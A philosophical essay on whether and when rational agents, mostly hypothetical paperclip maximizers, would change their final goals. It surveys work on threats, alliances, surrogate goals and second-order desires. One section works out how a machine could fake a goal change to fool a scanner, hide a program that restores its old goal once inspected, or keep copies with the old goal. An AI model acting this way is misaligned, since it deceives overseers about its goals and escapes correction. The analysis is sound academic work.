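Miller and colleagues imagine a villain who holds a gun to an agent's head and has a scanner that shows him the agent's utility function. He will shoot the agent and then destroy everything it values unless the agent changes its utility function to one he has chosen.

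Suppose his victim is the paperclip machine, and he wants it to give thumbtacks half the weight in its goal. If the machine keeps its goal, it has a 0.1 probability of surviving to make 1,000 paperclips, an expected total of 100. If it changes its goal, it survives for certain and makes 500 paperclips and 500 thumbtacks.

The villain looks only at the scanner, so offering to make thumbtacks wouldn't help the machine if its final goal were still only paperclips. If it keeps that goal, it can expect at most 100 paperclips, whatever policy it follows. Changing the goal is worth 500, so the change is better by the standard of the old goal. It is also a real change of final goal, because afterwards the machine would rank 500 paperclips and 500 thumbtacks above 600 paperclips alone, even if we restored its old beliefs, decision rule and interpretation.

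Miller and colleagues use this case to answer the objection behind the redundancy argument, because here the best behaviour under U includes changing U.

The machine should accept much worse terms than these. Any goal that leads it to make more than 100 paperclips is better than refusing, so the villain could demand almost nine tenths of its output.

This assumes that the villain will turn up and shoot regardless of the machine's policy. But many people who make threats choose victims they expect to give in. If the machine could visibly commit to refusing, and this kept the villain away with probability r, refusing would be worth 1,000r + 100(1 − r) paperclips, which is more than 500 when r is above 4/9. So the example works best with someone who isn't bargaining, such as an inspector who shuts down every machine whose goal leaves out human welfare.

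The inspector also has to care about the goal, not just what the machine will do. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about programmers who fear that their paperclip maximizer will one day turn them into paperclips. The machine gives their desires half the weight in its goal so that they won't turn it off. But the programmers mainly want to stay alive, and a binding policy of leaving people alone would reassure them just as well if they could check it. They might still prefer a new goal, because a goal covers situations that nobody thought to write into the policy. In that case the exception depends on the limits of checking policies, as it did with Alice.

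Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually want to change its utility function only if it cares how others treat it and those others can see at least part of the function. An agent that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its goal. Others may easily see part of the function, since an agent's choices tend to reveal what it wants. An agent spread across light-years would find it especially hard to keep up a deception, because it would have to store its code in many places and coordinate them.

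### Others who care what the agent wants

Bostrom's list included changing a goal to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about it. Suppose a woman will leave her house only to a nephew who loves music for its own sake. One nephew wants the house, but music bores him. If she can tell whether he loves music or just wants the house, he can't meet her condition by practising the piano every day, so wanting the house gives him a reason to try to learn to love music.

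An agent whose goal was to make a rival miserable might adopt whatever goal the rival would most hate it to have. A machine whose sole goal was to create paperclips would do this only if the rival's disappointment somehow led to more of them.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests two more deals of this kind. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products, and a system defeated in war would rather keep only some of its original goals than be destroyed. The marketer presumably wants sales, so a contract should be enough for him. The victor has a better reason to insist on a change of goal, because a defeated enemy that still hates him may break any agreement once it recovers.

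Miller and colleagues describe the strangest of these cases, crediting the idea to a 2019 podcast. A paperclip maximizer expects to meet hostile agents, so it changes its goal, in a way they can see, to make green paperclips enormously bad for it. The hostile agents then make green paperclips to hurt it, but by its original goal these are as good as any other paperclips.

Suppose the machine will make 1,000 paperclips and its enemies would destroy 300 of them, leaving 700. If the machine's goal changes so that it hates green paperclips, its enemies make 800 of those instead. The machine fights back, using up wire for 200 of its own paperclips, and destroys 400 of the green ones. That leaves 800 ordinary paperclips and 400 green ones. The total of 1,200 is much better than 700 by the old goal, though the result is very bad by the new one.

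To serve the old goal, the hatred must be strong enough to attract the enemies but not so strong that the machine gives up everything to fight them, and this balance may be hard to find. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a similar difficulty: a threatener may know something that makes the original goal the better target. For example, an enemy might have a cheap way to melt ordinary paperclips that the machine doesn't know about. A stronger hatred of green paperclips might still tempt this enemy, but it would also make the machine destroy more green paperclips.

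The plan also depends on what the enemies want and know. If they want to ruin whatever the machine originally cared about, and they know its history, they won't make any green paperclips. If they judge its feelings by its behavior, the machine can fake distress and keep its goal. A real change of goal serves the old one only if the enemies can read the machine's present goal and want to thwart that goal.

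Baumann suggests a version for threats, in which an agent adopts the surrogate goal of preventing something that is close to ideal by its original goal. Carrying out a threat against the new goal would then produce a very good outcome. He thinks this might work if the new goal stayed dormant until someone made a threat, but he calls it particularly brittle. He also quotes a neater construction by Stuart Armstrong, a utility function that gives 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to another and 0 to everything else. Under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible, an agent that maximizes this function brings about the first outcome and an enemy that minimizes it brings about the second.

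### Faking the change, or hiding a way back

The machine would serve its old goal even better if it could satisfy the villain without really changing. Suppose a false display fools his scanner with probability f, and he shoots any machine he catches faking. Faking is then worth 1,000f paperclips on average, so it beats the real change if f is above one half. A machine that fakes the change keeps the same final goal throughout. The machine in Miller and colleagues' story considers merely pretending to care about its programmers, but decides they would be too likely to catch it.

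The machine could also make the change and hide a program that later reverses it. Suppose the villain leaves after a tenth of the machine's working life, and the program then restores the old goal. The machine makes 50 paperclips while he is there and 900 afterwards, for a total of 950.

Two things could go wrong. The scanner might reveal the program, in which case the villain shoots. And the changed machine might find the program itself and remove it, since by its new goal going back would be a loss. If the scanner has a 20% chance of revealing the program and the changed machine has an even chance of removing it, the plan is worth

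0.8 × (0.5 × 950 + 0.5 × 500) = 580

paperclips, which is better than the 500 from an honest change. If the scanner's chance is above about 31%, the honest change is better.

While the new goal is in place, the machine ranks outcomes by it. Miller and colleagues note that the return to the old goal would have to be involuntary, because the changed machine wouldn't choose it. By the restoration test, the goal is therefore really revised twice, once when the villain scans the machine and again when the hidden program runs. But the old goal gave the machine reason only to replace it temporarily, as a way of getting it back. If we include the hidden program in the agent, part of the agent was serving the old goal all along. The machine would have reason to give up the old goal for good only if a lasting change served that goal better than every temporary one, and that requires others to be good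 at finding hidden programs.

Copies can serve the same purpose. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* mentions that a system can protect itself by making copies, or proxy agents that promote its utility function. The machine could send a copy with the old goal to a distant workshop before the villain arrives. The original could then change its own goal honestly, with nothing hidden in its code. If the villain would otherwise hunt for the copy, the machine would have even more reason, under its old goal, to change the original. The original's change would be complete even though another machine still had the old goal.

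Other agents can foresee these tricks, which makes even an honest change less valuable. They will trust a changed machine less if they think it might change back. The changed machine also has to search itself for a hidden program. If that search used wire that could have made 30 paperclips, an honest change under the villain's gun would be worth only 470 paperclips. Miller and colleagues expect many agents to look for ways to prove that their change is honest, perhaps by choosing utility functions that others can easily read in their code.

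People face a similar problem when they want others to trust them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that although a blush can give away a lie, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. In his economic model, people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help them commit to acts they will later be tempted to avoid. Similarly, an agent that can't fake its goals may get offers that others would never make to a skilled faker.

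### When part of a goal costs more than it is worth

A long utility function takes memory to store and time to apply. Suppose the machine's goal has a clause saying that paperclips made from radioactive wire don't count. Storing the clause uses resources that could have made 5 paperclips. The machine estimates a probability of 0.001 that it will ever be offered such wire. If it were offered the wire after deleting the clause, it would make 1,000 paperclips that its old goal counts as worthless, instead of 1,000 good ones.

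In general, an agent gains by deleting a part of its goal if

c > p · L

where c is the cost of keeping it, p is the probability that it will matter, and L is the loss if it matters and is missing. Here c is 5 and p · L is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so by its present goal the machine gains 4 paperclips by deleting the clause. (When a proof shows that a clause about a mathematical conjecture will never apply, p is zero and any storage cost is enough.)

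The machine's final goal has changed, although with probability 0.999 nobody will ever see the machine behave differently, apart from making a few extra paperclips with the spare memory. It used to prefer 900 ordinary paperclips to 1,000 radioactive ones, and it would now prefer the radioactive ones even if everything else were restored.

Before deleting the clause, the machine should look for a way to keep it that loses fewer paperclips. It could compress the clause, or store it on a disk outside its main memory and keep only a short reminder to consult the disk when a new kind of wire appears. Suppose keeping the compressed clause would mean making 2 fewer paperclips. Using the disk and the reminder would mean making only 0.3 fewer, but there would be a one in ten chance that the disk would fail before the machine needed it.

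| Option | Cost of storage | Expected loss | Total | Does the final goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the clause as it is | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Compress it | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Delete it | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Keep a copy outside | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No, unless the disk fails |

Judged by the old goal, keeping an outside copy is better than either deletion or compression. Without a disk, deletion would be best, because the drawbacks of compression still outweigh the value of the clause. An outside copy works like a goal pointer, so the machine should define its goal as the text it filed on a particular date, in case somebody later rewrites the copy.

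Compressing a goal leaves it unchanged only if the short version ranks every outcome as the long one did. A machine that replaced its clause with "paperclips from unknown suppliers don't count" would also save memory, but it would reject good paperclips from those suppliers, so this would be another real change of goal.

Bostrom's version of the exception also covers the computing resources needed to process part of a goal, but this burden is easier to avoid. If checking every coil for radioactivity takes too long, the machine can keep the clause and check only when an alarm sounds. This changes its decision rule without changing how it ranks outcomes.

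It is hard to say how often storage alone would force a deletion, but the table suggests why Omohundro thought it unlikely. The clause would have to take a lot of resources to store in every form, and matter so little, or so rarely, that losing it would do less harm than using those resources to keep it.

### A chain of changes

Once an agent has really changed its goal, it will judge the next change by the new goal. Miller and colleagues show how far this can take the agent from its original goal.

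A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance. So that each can trust the other, both adopt a goal that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. Miller and colleagues call the result a kind of "conservation of preferences". The first machine gives up half of its weight on paperclips, but the second takes on the same amount, so the alliance's total weight on paperclips stays the same.

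If the machines could bind themselves to a treaty and check that both were keeping it, they could get the same benefit with their old goals. Merging their goals has the practical advantage that neither machine has a reason to cheat afterwards, even in situations the treaty doesn't mention.

Then they meet a third, more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. It credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Here are some figures for the four possible results. The second goal scores each outcome as half the number of paperclips plus half the number of thumbtacks.

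| Result | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the first goal | Score by the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Alliance | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| War with the third machine | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Adopting its goal | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

The first change is good by the original goal, because it results in 600 paperclips instead of 400. But when the third machine arrives, the former paperclip maximizer judges its options by the second goal. Giving in scores 500 by that goal and war scores 200, so it agrees to hate paperclips, which is the worst possible result by its original goal.

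The second step is good evidence that the first was a real revision. If the machine had valued thumbtacks only as a means of keeping its ally, it would have compared 200 paperclips with none and gone to war. If it had only adopted a policy of treating the two products equally, it could still see that it was about to lose everything it wanted. The plan that was best beforehand is also unlikely to have included coming to hate paperclips.

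The disaster also depends on how the merged goal combines its two halves. If the allies had scored outcomes by the square root of the product of paperclips and thumbtacks, the alliance would still have scored 600 and war 200. But any outcome without paperclips would have scored zero, however many thumbtacks it contained, so both allies would have refused the third machine's terms.

### Keeping a veto for the first goal

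Miller and colleagues propose a different safeguard. When the machine changes its goal from U₁ to U₂, it should add to U₂ a huge penalty for any later change that makes things worse by U₁. It could do the same at every later step, so that each new change must be an improvement by all its past goals. With this safeguard, the machine in the example goes to war, because adopting the third machine's goal would reduce its paperclips from 200 to none.

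The safeguarded change is still a real revision, because the first goal, U₁, can only block changes of goal and doesn't affect any other choice. If the machine can make either 600 paperclips or 500 paperclips and 500 thumbtacks, it takes the second option, which ranks higher under U₂, although the first ranks higher under U₁.

The penalty leaves a gap because it applies only when someone's goal changes. Suppose the third machine says, "Keep your goal, but destroy your paperclips and make only thumbtacks." Under U₂, obeying still scores 500 and war 200, so the machine obeys and destroys its paperclips. It could close the gap by using U₁ to rule out every act that leads to fewer paperclips, but then U₁ would again determine all its choices, and the thumbtack maximizer would have no reason to trust it.

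The veto also rules out less when the machine's alternatives are worse. If a war would leave no paperclips at all, coming to hate them is no worse than the war by U₁, so the veto doesn't prevent it.

Giving every past goal a veto would not be desirable under U₁. A later change might produce more paperclips and far fewer thumbtacks, which would be an improvement under U₁, but a veto for U₂ would block it. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that the machine might try to limit the restrictions its later selves can add. But the more it does this, the less an ally that values thumbtacks can rely on it, since its preference for thumbtacks might disappear with the next change. In discussing how to fix a surrogate goal in place, Baumann similarly worries that making the utility function impossible to change could be a mistake if there turn out to be good reasons for a change that nobody has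 thought of yet.

### Would competition make goals converge?

Miller and colleagues' most ambitious argument is that machines in a fiercely competitive world give up almost everything they originally cared about. It starts from a puzzle that one of them gives his game theory students. Lord Voldemort destroys the remaining food in a city close to famine, then offers to remove the need to eat for the 70% of people who injure themselves most. If people can't agree to hold back, the competition continues until surviving is hardly better than dying, because until then anyone about to lose would rather injure himself a little more.

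For machines, they suggest a world in which each is paired at random with another every day. The two can reliably cooperate only if each one's utility function shows that it will cooperate with a partner that does the same. Let p be the share of a machine's utility function that it devotes to influencing others in this way. If resources increase with p, and machines with slightly fewer resources than their neighbours die, machines must compete to have the highest p. A machine with p at 51% gets better partners than one at 50%, so p rises towards 100%.

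They give four conditions for this: many machines compete for what they need to survive, being slightly less competitive is fatal, all the machines have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to reduce the competition. The example adds a fifth condition, that a machine can gain trust only through its utility function. If machines could verify one another's policies, a paperclip maximizer could visibly commit to being an excellent ally and keep p at zero.

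The fourth condition is doubtful too. The machines would all gain by agreeing on a maximum for p, and they could catch some of the cheats because their utility functions are partly visible. Miller and colleagues reply that a machine might exceed the limit in a way that only one neighbour could see, and they leave open whether such an agreement would last.

Even if the machines' original goals shrink, different goals may replace them in different machines. The most successful goal near a black hole might fail in the space between galaxies. A single master goal might still specify what to want in each place, though a machine might store only the local part to save memory. The best goal can also depend on what others want. Suppose an aggressive machine gets 4 points from meeting a passive one, which gets 1. Two passive machines get 2 each, and two aggressive ones get nothing. If a fraction a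 of the machines are aggressive, an aggressive machine averages 4(1 − a) and a passive one averages 2 − a. These are equal when a is two thirds, so the population settles into a mixture. For reasons like these, Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility.

Economists have an older version of the argument, in which competition leaves only firms that behave as though they were maximizing profit. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel dispute it in *What to maximize if you must* (2007). They show that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's real payoffs, some amount of distortion helps the player, so selection for high payoffs won't remove the distortion.

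For example, suppose two machines sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus the total number of units they produce. If both want only money, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one of them visibly values each sale as though it brought in an extra 3. It makes 6 units, its rival cuts back to 3, and the price falls to 3. The machine that values sales earns 18 and its rival earns 9. If the rival had still made 4 units, the first machine would have earned only 12, so valuing sales increases its earnings because the rival responds by producing less. If both machines value sales this way, each makes 5 units and earns only 10.

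This agrees with Miller and colleagues that goals shaped to influence others can win, and that rivals may compete away the benefit. But it also suggests that the winning goals needn't put survival or gathering resources first, since a machine whose only goal is money earns less here than one whose goals also include making sales. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that a separate rule of thumb for every new kind of interaction may require so much mental complexity that evolution favours agents that consistently pursue one utility function that includes some concern for others.

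If goals converge only because machines with the wrong goals die, no machine has revised its goal. A claimed exception needs a machine that changes its own goal to survive. For a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, such a change can serve that goal even if very little of it remains, because a dead machine makes no paperclips, while a survivor that gives them 1% of its weight may still make a great many. Dropping the last 1% is different, since a survivor that gives paperclips no weight may be worth no more by the original goal than a dead machine. A machine that already gives 99% of its weight to something else might drop the rest anyway. Miller and colleagues think it probably wouldn't, because it would have added a safeguard against this when it first changed its goal.

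## When an agent wants different goals, or drops a goal for no gain

An agent can have a reason to change its final goal even when nobody else can see that goal or cares about it, because some of its wants may be about its own wants. One agent on Bostrom's list, for example, wants to become compassionate. Many people have wishes of this kind, so this exception is less far-fetched than one that depends on a villain who can scan the agent's goals.

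### Wanting to be compassionate

Suppose a landlord values both his own comfort and being a compassionate man for their own sake, though at present he doesn't care about his tenants' troubles. If he stays as he is, he expects 1,000 points of comfort over the rest of his life. He could instead spend a year nursing in a hospice, which he expects would make him compassionate. The year, and the help he would give his tenants afterwards, would reduce his comfort by 100 points, but being compassionate is worth 150 points to him. The total is 900 + 150 = 1,050, so he goes to the hospice.

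His final goal really changes there. He used to be indifferent between two outcomes that were the same for him and differed only in whether a tenant recovered from an illness. Now he prefers the one in which she recovers, and he would still prefer it if we restored his old beliefs, decision rule and interpretation.

A new policy would not have done as well. If he had visited the sick and forgiven late rent without caring about anybody, he would have lost the same comfort and gained none of the 150 points. The redundancy argument therefore doesn't apply.

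We can write a goal like his as

U = W + m(g)

where m(g) scores the final goal, g, that the agent has, and W scores everything else that happens. If the agent expects to lose L on W by replacing g with g′, its present goal favours the replacement when

m(g′) − m(g) > L

For the landlord, this is 150 > 100. The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goal assumes that there is no m.

Only part of the landlord's goal has changed. Apart from his own character, he used to care only about his comfort, and now he has to weigh it against his tenants' welfare. His wish to be compassionate gave him a reason to make this change, and he still has that wish. He never wanted comfort as a way of being compassionate, so the wish wasn't his one real final goal all along, though Petersen's dilemma about adjusting goals might suggest it was. Nor is his compassion only a way of serving that wish. If he now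 helped his tenants only to keep up his character, he wouldn't be compassionate, and the year in the hospice would have failed.

We could find out whether it failed by offering him a trade. Suppose a hospital will cure 100 of his sick tenants if he takes a drug that makes him permanently callous, leaving aside his comfort and any good he might do later. If he cares only about his character, he refuses, because he would lose 150 points. If he also values each recovery at 2 points, the cures are worth 200 and he takes the drug. Judged by the goal he had when he went to the hospice, this is a bad trade, because the cures count for nothing and he has lost the compassion he wanted. He had reason under his old goal to make a change that later worked against it, much as the paperclip maximizer's alliance did.

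We should also check that he wants compassion for its own sake. If he wants it because compassionate people have more friends, he should lose interest when he learns that they don't. His case would then belong with those in which other people respond to an agent's goals.

Fulfilling a wish about one's own goals can even remove that wish. Someone who dislikes how much he worries about his character might want, for its own sake, to stop caring what sort of person he is. If he succeeds, he no longer has the wish that led him to change. His case resembles Omohundro's example of a system that does best by overwriting its own utility function. But such a person probably more often wants to stop worrying because worrying makes him miserable, in which case his final goal is to be less miserable.

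### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) defines a second-order desire as a desire to have or not to have some other desire. Frankfurt was most interested in people who want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. His unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the desire to stay off it.

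Curing a drug addict may not change his final goal. If he already prefers a life without the drug, the craving only keeps him from acting on that preference, so the cure changes how he decides. One commenter on the online essay *To what degree do we have goals* would press a button to remove a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved, but wouldn't press one to remove a desire for peace on earth. This suggests that peace is one of the commenter's final goals and heroin isn't.

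The button test isn't conclusive, because someone may value a thing for its own sake and want even more to stop valuing it. An envious man might really want his brother to fail, yet hate this about himself. If he presses a button that removes his envy, his final goal changes, and the change is an improvement judged by his old goal, for the same reason as in the landlord's case.

Frankfurt also describes a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he felt a desire for the drug himself. The doctor doesn't want this desire ever to move him to take the drug. His final goal of helping his patients gives him a reason to acquire the desire, and pretending to have it wouldn't give him the same understanding. But if he feels the craving and never gives it any weight, even when nothing else is at stake, he ranks outcomes as he did before, so the craving need not be a new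 final goal.

David Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (1994) describes goals that we can achieve only by acquiring new final goals. He calls these goals "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery. For example, a widow might want something to live for. Keeping busy isn't enough, because she has to care about something. She takes up beekeeping, and after a year or two she cares about the bees for their own sake.

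Suppose a woman bought beehives because she wanted something to care about, but now feeds the bees in winter because they would otherwise starve. If she valued them only as a source of purpose, she would give them up for an equally absorbing place in a choir and let them die without regret. If she would turn down the choir to save them, they have become a final goal.

The old goal may give an agent a reason to make this change without determining which new goal the agent adopts. Suppose a life with something to live for is worth 80 points to the widow and a life without it is worth 20. Beekeeping and choral singing would each bring her to 80, so her wish gives her a reason to acquire a new final goal but no reason to prefer one of these to the other. The wish also persists, so if disease kills the bees, she has a reason to look for something else.

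### The future parent

Bostrom's future parent is like the landlord if she already wants to be someone who loves another person for that person's own sake. Her present goal is then to have the new goal, which she can achieve only by really loving the child.

If she wants the experiences and social role of a parent instead, her old goal favours the change only because she can't have them without changing. A hypothetical treatment could give her all the feelings of a parent, and lead her to do all that parents do, without making her value the child for its own sake. A woman who wanted to love someone would refuse the treatment, but one who wanted only the feelings and the role would have no objection, unless her idea of being a parent included loving the child.

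Bostrom's other reason for such changes was to reduce conflict between goals. Suppose someone wants to travel and wants a family, and keeps giving up plans for one to pursue the other. Judged by either wish alone, a life devoted to that wish scores 10, a life devoted to the other scores 0, and a life of going back and forth scores 3. A coin toss that permanently removed one of the wishes would have an expected score of 5 by either wish, which is better than going back and forth, although the outcome will score 0 by one of them. But if she could toss a coin and stick to the plan it chose, she would get the same result and keep both wishes, so she needs to lose one only if she can't commit herself in this way.

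A less flattering possibility is that she wants an heir for the farm. An heir is worth 200 points to her, and she expects that she will come to love the child and spend 60 points' worth of the farm's money on it. Having the child is still worth 140 points, so she has it. Her present goal would be better served if she had the child and didn't love it, so that goal favours coming to love the child only as long as she can't get an heir without doing so.

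In all these cases, her final goal really changes if she comes to value the child's welfare for its own sake. She would then prefer that the child do well after her death, even if this made no difference to her while she lived. The clearest exception is the case in which she wants to love someone, because a better way of getting the other benefits of parenthood would not remove her reason to change.

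### The timing problem

The landlord, the widow and the parent all acquire new goals that bring some gain by the standard of their old ones. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler consider an agent that gains nothing by dropping a goal, and argue that it can do so without being irrational in the way that matters here.

Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, while ends-rationality is choosing one's ends for good reasons. An example Bostrom borrows from Parfit helps show the difference. A man cares in the normal way about his pains and pleasures, except that he never cares about those of a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. There may be something wrong with what he wants, but he can still be excellent at planning for it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this skill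 at planning and choosing means, so his argument for goal preservation can't rely on ends-rationality.

Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. To follow their argument, suppose the paperclip machine has wire for 1,000 paperclips, which it plans to make on Tuesday, but it deletes its goal at midnight on Monday.

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goals, but only to goals that it has.
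2. Until midnight, the machine has its goal and hasn't failed to pursue it.
3. After midnight, the wire lies unused, but the machine no longer has a goal that requires it.
4. So at no time does the machine have the goal and neglect a means that the goal requires.

They claim that an agent that drops its goal hasn't broken a requirement of means-rationality. They don't predict that machines will do this, and they accept that keeping a goal is usually sensible because it usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

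One common account of these requirements makes this easier to believe. On this account, which Way defends in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, we must either intend the necessary means to an end or not intend the end. A student who intends to pass an exam but doesn't intend to study can comply by deciding to study or by giving up on the exam, and the requirement doesn't favour either option.

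The obvious reply is that the machine goes wrong when it decides to delete its goal. Just before midnight, it still wants as many paperclips as possible, including the ones it could make on Tuesday. It expects 1,000 if it keeps its goal and none if it doesn't, so keeping the goal is a necessary means to those paperclips. The machine neglects this means while it still has the goal, so the second step of the argument is false. This holds even though the machine hasn't started Tuesday's work. The philosopher John Brunero argues that someone can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before doing anything to carry it out.

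Southan and colleagues answer that the goal is a special kind of means. An agent normally shouldn't give up something it will need later. But if it gives up the goal of making paperclips, it is no longer trying to make them when they fail to appear, so it never falls short of a goal it has at the time.

This seems to confuse neglecting a means with failing to reach an end. Someone who wants to hear a concert in June but lets the last ticket go in May has neglected the means in May, although she doesn't miss the concert until June. Similarly, the machine can neglect the means on Monday even though no paperclips are missing until Tuesday.

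The answer would work for an agent with a different goal. Suppose the wire has a one in ten chance of being faulty, in which case it will make no paperclips. Here is how two machines would score the options on Monday night.

| What the machine wants | Keep the goal of making paperclips | Delete it |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 900 paperclips expected | 0 paperclips |
| To fall as little short as possible of whatever goals it has at the time | 100 short expected | 0 short |

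The second machine does best by deleting the goal. Similarly, a person whose strongest wish is never to be disappointed has a reason to stop wanting things. This is a real exception, but like the landlord's case, it depends on a preference about one's own goals. A machine that only wants paperclips gets no such benefit from wanting them less.

Even if Southan and colleagues are right about what rationality requires, we can predict what a machine of the usual kind will do without judging which acts are irrational. It picks the option with more paperclips, as it did when someone offered to make it want staples. The machine can delete its goal deliberately only if something in it selects that act. If that something is another thing the machine wants, we can add it to U and see whether the gain outweighs the lost paperclips. If it is a random fault, the machine had no reason for the deletion.

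Some agents would be indifferent to a change of goal, though, such as the machine with one second left to run, or one that counts only the paperclips it makes in the next minute. If that last machine counted the next two minutes, it would usually no longer be indifferent, because with a different goal it would do something else in the second minute.

An agent can have a slight reason to keep even a goal it has already achieved. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, notes that in some branches of AI, a goal is a state that a system either brings about or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips. Such a goal might seem safe to drop once achieved, but Bostrom points out that a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on checking them after it had made them. If it is 99% sure that all 32 meet the specification, another inspection could make it surer,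 and it has nothing better to do.

Another reply is that the machine could be irrational over a period even though it is never irrational at any one moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the general idea, which comes from the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum. Suppose a woman starts building a rowing boat, drops it for a canoe, and then drops the canoe for a raft. After ten years she has a shed full of half-built hulls. By the timing argument, she was not irrational any time she changed her mind, yet something seems to have gone wrong over the ten years. That judgment is persuasive if she wanted to go out on the water the whole time. If she had no lasting goal, it is harder to say what she did wrong, and the machine after midnight is more like that.

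The timing problem doesn't help the search for exceptions, whether or not dropping a goal is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains that what someone has reason to do may differ from what would be coherent for them to do. Southan and colleagues argue that dropping a goal can be coherent. But the machine's old goal gives it no reason to do so, since the deletion results in 900 fewer paperclips.

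### When a goal seems to lose its point

Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a general artificial intelligence may well change its final goal as it learns about the world. He thinks the usual argument for goal preservation, which he calls the "finality argument", mistakenly treats what an agent wants as entirely separate from what it believes. In his view, beliefs affect both what a goal means and whether the agent considers it valid.

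Totschnig's point about meaning extends Petersen's question about what counts as a paperclip. Petersen allowed that an exact technical description might leave nothing to work out. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on theories too, as when the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If someone had left us instructions to remove the phlogiston from a room, we would have to decide whether to follow them as the writer meant them or as he would have meant them had he known about oxygen. Totschnig compares this to the long dispute about how to interpret a political constitution.

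He concedes that the goal may keep the same wording, but says that "for all practical purposes" the agent is deciding for itself what its goal will be. That may be right as a warning to designers, who can't foresee the result. But as with the diamond machine, reinterpreting a goal adds to it only where the old goal left a gap.

The argument about validity goes further, and Totschnig calls it "incontrovertible". A general intelligence would understand itself and its history as well as the outside world, so it would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal is valid only if some value or principle supports it, so it would pursue a goal we gave it only if its own values supported that goal. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but Totschnig expects such a machine to change its original goal whichever is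 right. He thinks people sometimes change the direction of their lives in the same way, because they have come to see the source of value differently.

Suppose the paperclip machine studies philosophy and concludes that nothing makes paperclips worth making. Whether it stops depends on its final goal. If it always wanted to do whatever is worth doing, and had assumed that this meant making paperclips, it stops making them. Its final goal is the same, and only its belief about what that goal requires has changed. If it simply wants paperclips, it can accept the conclusion as a fact about the world and keep making them, because it still values outcomes by the number of paperclips.

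The machine might also be one that loses any goal it can't justify. Its final goal would then really change, as Totschnig predicts. But the old goal still wouldn't favour the change. Before studying philosophy, the machine could foresee that it might end up making no paperclips as a result. Suppose studying would also make it a better reasoner and raise its output from 1,000 paperclips to 1,100, unless it lost its goal and made none. Studying is the better choice by its old goal if the probability of losing the goal is below 1/11, or about 9%. At 5%, the machine studies and accepts the risk, but it would give up some paperclips to remove the risk if it could.

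Bostrom had already allowed that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but he thinks an agent could plan perfectly well and still lack the ability to understand them fully. Totschnig could reply that such an agent isn't really a general intelligence. The dispute would then be about whether very capable machines will be ends-rational as well as means-rational, and neither of them has shown that one kind of rationality leads to the other.

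In her reply to Totschnig, Dennis describes one way to build a machine that chooses its goals by its values. It has utility functions at several levels, with "maximize paperclips" near the bottom and "serve humanity" above it. When the world has enough paperclips, the higher function replaces the lower one with something more useful. Dennis expects Totschnig to say that this machine still isn't fully autonomous because it can't change the function at the top. She is less sure, and thinks many people would call it autonomous. Whether or not it is autonomous, its final goal hasn't changed, because making paperclips was a subgoal.

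Dennis also thinks that machines could change their utility functions without any insight into value. No machine can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, so it might change its goal without expecting to. For instance, it might install an update to speed up its presses and discover too late, or never, that the update also changed what it wanted. This limits how far we can rely on goal preservation, but it doesn't show that the old goal gave the machine a reason to adopt the new one.

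A machine that doesn't always look for the best option could also change its goal knowingly. Dennis notes that when time or memory is short, it can be better to take a good enough action quickly than to spend a long time finding the best one. Suppose the machine accepts the first plan it expects to make at least 900 paperclips. The first one it finds would make 950 but replace the machine's goal at the end, when more work would still be possible. The machine accepts it, although another hour of searching would have turned up a plan that made 1,000 and kept the goal. If that hour would have reduced output by only 10 paperclips, the machine's decision rule led to a worse result by its own goal. If it would have reduced output by 100, accepting the first plan was the best choice, but the machine was in the same position as the farmer who wanted an heir. It accepted a new goal because it couldn't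 get the plan's other benefits without one.
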